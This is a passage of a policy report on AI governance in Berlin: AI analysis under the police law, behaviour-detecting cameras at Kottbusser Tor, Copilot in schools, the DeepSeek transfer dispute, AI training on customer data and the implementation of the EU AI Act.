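The coalition did add protections. Only the head of the state criminal police office, the deputy, or senior officers appointed for this purpose may order an analysis with a self-learning system. People must be able to follow the reasoning behind every result, and the police may base further measures only on the original data, not on the system's conclusions. This last rule is probably the most useful because officers must find the grounds for a measure in the records themselves, but it does not control whose records they look at first. The Commissioner also asked for minimum technical standards on explainability, regular tests for bias, and checks every six months where self-learning systems are in use. The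 law requires the police's own data protection officer to carry out a check every two years.

#### Will the law reach a court?

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group that litigates against surveillance laws, is an obvious candidate to bring a case. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Fraktion der CDU und der Fraktion der SPD* (Werdermann, 2025), a statement on the first draft, cites the group's many constitutional complaints, including those over the police laws of Baden-Württemberg and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Opponents of Hesse's revised rules on data analysis have also filed a complaint, and a judgment on it could settle much of the argument about section 47a.

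It is unclear whether anyone has filed a complaint against the Berlin law. A complaint directly against a statute must normally reach the Federal Constitutional Court within a year of the statute taking effect. The old version of the ASOG applied until 23 December 2025, so the deadline is just before Christmas 2026. After that, people could still challenge individual police measures in the ordinary courts.

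### The case for AI cameras, and the evidence

The coalition parties defended the cameras at a committee hearing on 1 June 2026, according to the record of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Burkard Dregger of the CDU described a demonstration he had seen in Stuttgart, in which the software detected a man who drew a machete and ran through a crowd, and officers on the square disarmed him within 60 seconds. Dregger also expects the cameras to help with fires and medical emergencies.

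Martin Matz of the SPD stressed that the police unit guarding embassies and other buildings has been overloaded, particularly since 2023, and said he hopes cameras can take over some of its work. He argued that the ban on live biometric identification addresses the public's greatest fear. The interior senator, Iris Spranger (SPD), said the project was a test of whether behaviour analysis was suitable at selected places, not the start of a citywide system.

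The opposition was not convinced. Niklas Schrader of the Left recalled that the police had first planned to test the technology at the parliament building and dropped the plan only after members protested. Vasili Franco of the Greens feared that the cameras would help the police direct operations without reducing crime, and that this would become an argument for filming the whole city.

Results from other German cities are discouraging. According to Botta and colleagues, a pilot project in Mannheim began in 2018, but in March 2025 its alerts were still used only to improve the software. At Hansaplatz in Hamburg, the system could not reliably tell a punch from a hug. It produced 1,140 alerts in two months, of which the police considered eleven relevant.

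Only 11 of the 1,140 alerts, about 1%, were real. Over two months that is about 19 alerts a day, and an officer at a screen can dismiss 19 false alarms without much trouble. The greater risk is that she gets used to dismissing them and misses a real one, which comes about once every five or six days. The figures also do not show how many incidents the software missed. Newer software may do better, but Berlin would need to test that on its own streets.

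Dregger's example also depends on officers who are already on the square. If a patrol takes ten minutes to arrive, early detection may help solve a crime but will seldom prevent one. Botta and colleagues found no plan in the reform for rapid intervention or its staff costs.

Verfassungsblog's *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) warns that the rules against discrimination are vague and that automated analysis could reinforce stereotypes. For instance, the software may classify a disabled person's movements or a homeless person's daily life as suspicious. Such errors would be especially hard to avoid at Kottbusser Tor, where Berlin wants to start.

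### Kottbusser Tor and Warschauer Brücke

On 13 February 2026, the police invited bids for the cameras at crime-ridden places. Five companies applied. The IT company adesso won the contract and Staige supplies the software, according to the Senate's September answer to Franco's written question, *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften* (2026).

| Place | Planned start, as of September 2026 | Costs given by the Senate |
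|---|---|---|
| Kottbusser Tor | fourth quarter of 2026 | €1.888 million investment, about €349,000 a year to run until 2029 |
| Warschauer Brücke | by the end of 2026 | none yet |
| Alexanderplatz | 2027 | none yet |
| Görlitzer Park | 2027 | none yet |

The cameras at Kottbusser Tor alone would cost roughly €2.9 million, including three full years of operation. The Senate wants to use money from the federal special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, arguing that the cameras are lasting digital infrastructure.

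When the Senate answered on 6 September, the equipment for the test at Kottbusser Tor still had to be installed and calibrated, so the Senate could not give a start date. The test may have started since then. Signs about the cameras are planned at the entrances to the area.

The plan begins with a four-week test under real conditions. The police and the contractor will then assess the system together, using feedback from users and regular reports. The Senate does not intend to commission an outside study because it regards the software as an established product with many other customers. This argument is weak because other customers' purchases do not show that the software works at a crowded junction in Kreuzberg. The contractor also has an interest in a good result. The law requires a review of the effect on crime at least every two years, but crime at one square also depends on how many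 officers are there and where offenders move. Botta and colleagues want an independent evaluation, annual figures on false alarms, and a rule that the power lapses if the results are poor.

The next government may see this differently. The Greens and the Left, which criticised the project in opposition, are now negotiating with the SPD. The SPD voted for the law, and its senator runs the project. Section 24e allows but does not require the police to use such cameras, so a new Senate could stop at Kottbusser Tor without changing the law.

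### Schools

In autumn 2024 the education department gave teachers access to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, through the Berlin school portal for preparing lessons. The department had not consulted the Commissioner, and she opened formal proceedings.

Teachers log in with a personal six-digit number that can identify them when combined with other data. They could also enter information about pupils, perhaps by accident. Berlin has around 35,000 teachers and more than 400,000 pupils, so the Commissioner assumed a high risk. In such cases the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written examination of the risks and countermeasures, before the processing starts. The department had not met this requirement or the rules on technical safeguards. After several requests, the Commissioner issued a reprimand and told the department to comply, for example by teaching staff how to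 handle personal data when they use the assistant.

The department involved her early in its next project, a chatbot that the media institute of the federal states is developing for schools. Teachers can give pupils access to it for a limited time in a protected environment. The Data Protection Conference is handling questions that affect all states, while she advises on those specific to Berlin.

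She also wanted the school law to provide a proper basis for AI. The education department took up her proposal in 2025 and drafted a rule, and since July 2026 the law has contained a separate section on AI, 64e. During the consultation on the school law amendments, she insisted that lawmakers first define a task and then grant the power to process the data needed for it. In her view, some of the draft's other rules failed this test because they gave the school authorities access to pupils' data without a recognisable task.

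Section 64e does not replace the impact assessment, which the GDPR requires separately. If the department introduced another assistant the way it introduced Copilot, it would probably receive another reprimand. But the Commissioner says she expects the department to offer schools only AI that they can use without risk to data protection rights. No chatbot with a free text box can meet that standard if it is taken literally, because a teacher can always type in a pupil's name.

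### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot app is available in German. It has no office in the EU, but the GDPR still applies because the company offers its service to people in Germany. The app sends users' entries, chat histories, uploaded files and location data to servers in China.

The European Commission has not recognised China's level of data protection as adequate, so DeepSeek must provide suitable safeguards when it transfers users' data there. The company could not show the Commissioner that its users would have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies in China. In May 2025 she told DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from the German app stores, but it refused.

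She then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Three other state data protection authorities were closely involved. The step was inventive because a fine is hard to collect from a company with no presence in the EU, but Apple and Google control the main routes to its users. The act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information connected with an unlawful service. However, a report under Article 16 only obliges a platform to examine the matter and decide whether it agrees.

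Both companies refused to block the app. At the end of 2025 the Commissioner was planning to use the companies' internal complaint procedures, with out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible next step. Her objection concerns the app and its transfers to China, so it does not prevent a Berlin company from running one of DeepSeek's freely available models on its own servers.

### Companies that train AI on customer data

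In two of the Commissioner's cases from 2025, companies used ordinary business records to train AI. The first involved a debt collection company that used AI to work out when, how and in what tone to contact each debtor. It trained its models on the debtors' data but disclosed this only on its website, not in the privacy notice sent with its first demand for payment. The Commissioner held that the first notice should have included this information, because people do not expect a company they have no contract with to train AI on data about their debts.

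The company also believed that it had made the data anonymous by removing the links to names, addresses and account numbers. The commissioner's technical staff found that they could still identify most of the people, because the company had kept hash values of names, addresses and dates of birth. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same code, so anyone with a list of names and birth dates can calculate the hashes and compare them with the ones the company kept.

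In the second case, a property platform used several hundred thousand customer messages to train a system to sort enquiries. The messages probably came from more than 10,000 people, and the company told none of them. It relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis. Following a January 2025 judgment of the European Court of Justice, the Commissioner decided that a company cannot use this basis if it has not told people what those interests are, so the training was unlawful. She passed both cases to the unit in her office that decides on fines.

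A third dispute concerns companies that let users object to AI training, then postpone or change their plans and treat the earlier objections as void. The companies argue that there was nothing to object to because the original training never took place. The Commissioner replies that people may object at any time, including before processing begins, and that their objection remains valid if the company modifies its plans. Her view is more convincing. Otherwise, a company could announce a new plan every few months until users stopped objecting, and a later objection may achieve little once a model has been trained on their data.

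### More complaints, partly thanks to chatbots

AI has also changed the Commissioner's workload. Her office received 9,224 submissions from the public in 2025, about 50% more than the 6,036 it received in 2024. Of these, 2,856 were formal complaints and the rest were requests for advice.

She names chatbots as a considerable reason for the increase, because they direct people to her office and help them write their submissions. She does not say how many submissions resulted from this, and there were other causes, including trouble with banks, debt collectors and companies that force customers to use an app. Some of the extra work is useful, as people who would not have known where to complain now do. But chatbots also raise false hopes about the outcome, and her staff have to check references in submissions, some of which have cited court judgments and legal literature that do not exist.

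The Commissioner says that longer waiting times can hardly be avoided. She already asks authorities to work through a standard procedure on their own before they seek her advice on a digital project. She also claims a role in supervising the AI Act, which would add to her work. She is now considering using AI in her own office as well.

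## Berlin's part in applying the EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds Berlin's authorities directly, without a law from the city's House of Representatives. But each member state has to name the authorities that supervise compliance. Germany did so in a federal implementing law that took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Under the AI Act, Berlin's departments, districts and police are deployers when they use AI systems. The state must also supervise some AI systems, including those of its own authorities.

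### Which rules already apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* covers the changes). The dates are now as follows:

| Start date | Rules |
|---|---|
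| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices, staff competence |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions; marking of AI output by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed fields, such as policing, schooling and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems built into products |

The two high-risk dates come from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry association. The EU kept the August 2026 date for the transparency duties, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But it gave providers of older systems four more months to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

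The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities extra time, until 2 August 2030, to make high-risk systems comply if they were already in use when the high-risk rules began to apply. If the amendment did not change that date, a system that a Berlin authority introduces before December 2027 could run for years without meeting those rules.

### The federal implementing law

The law divides supervision among several bodies. According to the published text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the main ones are:

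- The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy and telecommunications, is the market surveillance authority wherever the law names no one else. It therefore supervises most companies.
- An independent chamber at the Agency supervises high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, justice and elections.
- Authorities that already check products such as toys, lifts and medical devices also check the AI in them. Many of these are state authorities.
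- The federal financial regulator supervises AI in banking and insurance.
- Authorities chosen under state law supervise AI that the states' own public bodies use or put on the market.

The last rule takes precedence over the chamber's powers. The chamber can supervise the Federal Police, but not Berlin's police. If a company sells high-risk software to the Berlin police, the chamber probably supervises the company, while a Berlin authority supervises how the police use the software. A joint federal and state committee is supposed to prevent contradictory interpretations, but its discussions are not binding.

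Residents can send any complaint about a breach of the AI Act to the Agency. If the complaint concerns a Berlin authority, the Agency must pass it to the responsible supervisor and tell the complainant who that is.

As with data protection, supervisors cannot fine public authorities. They can demand documents and order changes, but they must first give the body that oversees the authority a chance to comment. In urgent cases they may skip this step, except with law enforcement agencies. Berlin's interior department would therefore hear of a planned order against the police before it took effect.

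### The dispute over who should supervise

In May 2024 the Data Protection Conference and the Commissioner proposed that the data protection authorities supervise AI under the Act. Companies and agencies would then deal with one authority for both personal data and AI. The federal digital ministry (BMDS) instead made the Federal Network Agency the default authority in its draft *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025).

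According to the committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the governing CDU/CSU argued in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that choosing the Agency brings expertise together and avoids building new structures. The ministry gave a more contentious reason in its draft. It wanted to remove obstacles to innovation and noted that data protection authorities focus mainly on protecting fundamental rights.

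Meike Kamp, the Commissioner, objected that this was a reason to involve them, particularly in policing and border control. In *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), a joint statement by the state data protection authorities, she said the plan would massively weaken fundamental rights. She also argued that the AI Act had already given the task to data protection authorities, so German lawmakers could not give it to anyone else.

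Her legal argument goes somewhat too far. Article 74(8) of the AI Act lets a member state name another authority for high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, if it meets the same conditions of independence as a data protection authority. The better question, which a court may eventually have to decide, is whether the new chamber meets those conditions. By law it takes no instructions, but its three members are the Agency's president and two vice-presidents. The Left in the Bundestag doubted that this overlap satisfied the Act, and the Greens also wanted a more independent body.

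Which supervisor would be simpler to deal with depends on the organisation. A company that sells the same software throughout Germany would probably rather deal with one federal agency than with 17 state data protection authorities. A Berlin district office already answers to the Commissioner, so a separate AI supervisor would add another authority. Under either arrangement, supervisors must involve the data protection authorities when their field is affected. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2026), pointed out that EU case law requires other authorities to coordinate with them on data protection questions.

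Kamp and her colleagues did prevail on one point, the supervision of AI in state authorities. The ministry originally wanted the Agency to do this too. Kamp and her colleagues called that unconstitutional, at least where the authorities carry out the states' own tasks, and the final law leaves this supervision to the states.

### Berlin's vote in the Bundesrat

Some state governments did not want it. In the Bundesrat, the federal chamber in which they sit, the digital committee recommended sending the law to the mediation committee, which negotiates changes with the Bundestag. Its motion, Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), called for a fundamental revision. The committee objected that the law left most supervision to the states, both for products and for the states' own use of AI. It feared that:

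- many state authorities would interpret the same rules differently
- responsibilities would be hard to follow
- every state would have to compete for scarce specialists.

It wanted federal supervision throughout and asked the federal government to examine lawful ways to achieve this, such as a treaty between the federation and the states. The Bundesrat had already asked in March for the Agency to take over the product cases, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*.

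The concern about cost was reasonable. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), a federal body that checks the cost of new laws, put the cost at about €33.1 million a year for the states and €15.9 million for the federation. If the states' cost were divided by population, Berlin's share would be roughly €1.5 million a year.

On 10 July 2026, Berlin voted against the motion (Land Berlin, *Ergebnisliste mit Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Berlin*, 2026) and Hamburg abstained (Hamburger Senat, 2026). The motion failed, and the Bundesrat decided not to call the mediation committee (Bundesrat, 2026).

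The Senate gave no reasons in its published voting list, so the vote does not show that it preferred state supervision. It may have wanted to avoid mediation, which would have further delayed a law that was already late, since the AI Act required member states to name their authorities by August 2025. It may also have voted this way because the CDU and SPD, which then governed Berlin, had passed the law in the Bundestag.

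### Who supervises Berlin's authorities now?

It is unclear whether Berlin has chosen an authority to supervise AI in its own administration, and no Berlin law appears to name one. If none does, the Agency has no obvious authority to forward a complaint to when it concerns a district office's AI system.

Responsibility is clearer for products, because the bodies that already checked them in Berlin automatically received the matching AI tasks in July. The state office for occupational safety and technical safety, LAGetSi, is probably one of these bodies. IHK's *Organisation der Marktüberwachung im Land Berlin* (2018) includes it in an overview of the city's product supervision, though responsibilities may have changed since.

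For its own administration, Berlin could choose the Commissioner, a Senate department or a body shared with other states. The choice is narrower for high-risk police systems because Article 74(8) also binds Berlin. Neither the interior department nor the Senate Chancellery would be independent enough. The Commissioner is therefore the obvious candidate, unless Berlin wants to set up a new independent authority.

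Berlin's data protection commissioner already knows the administration's AI projects, and she and her colleagues have said that the data protection authorities have the necessary skills and structures. But she also reports having limited staff to advise on such projects (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *Jahresbericht 2025*). If the House gives her the task without more posts, complaints will take longer to process.

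The next Senate may be open to the idea. In the Bundestag, the Greens proposed that data protection authorities issue binding guidelines for AI supervisors, and the Left supported their motion. Both parties are now negotiating to govern Berlin, although their Berlin branches need not take the same position as the federal parties.

The federal government must review the supervisory structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. The main high-risk duties start less than two months before that deadline, so the first review can draw on little experience with them.

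### What a Berlin authority has to do

Since 2025, Article 4 has required Berlin authorities to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough for their work. Section 16a requires instruction before staff use an AI system, which is meant to meet this duty. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, negotiators on the 2026 amendment discussed softening Article 4. The EU duty may therefore now be weaker, but Section 16a still requires the instruction.

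The authority must also avoid prohibited practices. It may not, for example:

- score people on their social behaviour and treat them badly as a result in an unrelated matter
- infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

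From December 2027 an authority that uses a high-risk system will have further duties:

- **Human oversight:** it must assign trained people who have the authority to overrule the system.
- **Operation:** it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months.
- **Information:** it must tell residents if the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. In many cases they can also demand an explanation of the system's role.
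- **Fundamental rights impact assessment:** before first use, it must write down whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong.
- **Registration:** it must enter its use of the system in an EU database. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.

The impact assessment can build on the one that data protection law requires, but it covers more. A system that ranks applicants for a benefit might handle their data securely and still disadvantage people with poor German. The authority must send the results to its market surveillance authority, which is another reason for Berlin to name one.

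AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, belong in a national register that the Agency keeps, but the federal law exempts the states' public bodies. If a Berlin authority used AI as a safety component in traffic control, the system might appear in neither register. Section 16a would require the authority to notify the state's central IT management, but not the public.

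Berlin has not added prohibitions of its own. The Senat von Berlin confirmed this in September 2025 in answer to a question about generative AI. It pointed to the Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems and named help with processing applications as one possible use. Those requirements were then less than a year away, but they have since been postponed. Berlin is therefore relying on rules that mostly do not apply yet, and until they do, it has to rely more on data protection law and Section 16a.

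### Two examples: a text assistant and a camera

A text assistant such as BärGPT normally falls under the transparency duties. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with a machine matters little here, since staff know they have opened an AI assistant. The provider must also mark generated text so that software can detect it. This duty has applied to older systems since 2 December. It does not apply where the assistant only helps with standard editing or leaves the meaning of a text largely unchanged, so correcting a letter is exempt, but writing a new one probably is not. An office that publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility.

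The assistant's risk category is difficult to determine when an official uses it on a housing benefit application. Assessing whether someone is entitled to a public benefit is a high-risk use, but the Act makes an exception for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, provided the system does not profile people. Translating the application should qualify for the exception. A summary that lists "reasons for refusal" is much closer to an assessment. An office that turns a general assistant into a tool for such assessments may also take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a deployer's. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems might settle some of these cases, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

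Cameras that analyse behaviour, like those planned for Kottbusser Tor, are harder to place. They do not become high-risk systems merely because the police use them. The Act lists particular uses, and three are relevant here:

- **Remote biometric identification:** this does not fit, because Berlin's police law forbids the cameras to identify people.
- **Emotion recognition:** the Act's definition includes inferring intentions from biometric data. Software that detects a punch probably falls outside it, but software that flags someone as about to attack might not.
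- **Assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence:** this could cover an alert about a suspicious person, though lawmakers seem to have had assessments of known individuals in mind.

A system that only reports people lying on the ground is probably not high-risk. If a system also looks for signs that a crime is about to happen, the police would do better to treat it as high-risk and carry out the impact assessment voluntarily. They could also ask the Agency, which advises public bodies on classification and publishes its main reasons, but Berlin would first have to sign an agreement with the Agency and pay for the advice.

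Even if the cameras count as high-risk, the duties may take effect too late to affect those at Kottbusser Tor. The Senate has given running costs there only until 2029, and the police might not have to comply until August 2030 under the transition rules for existing public systems.
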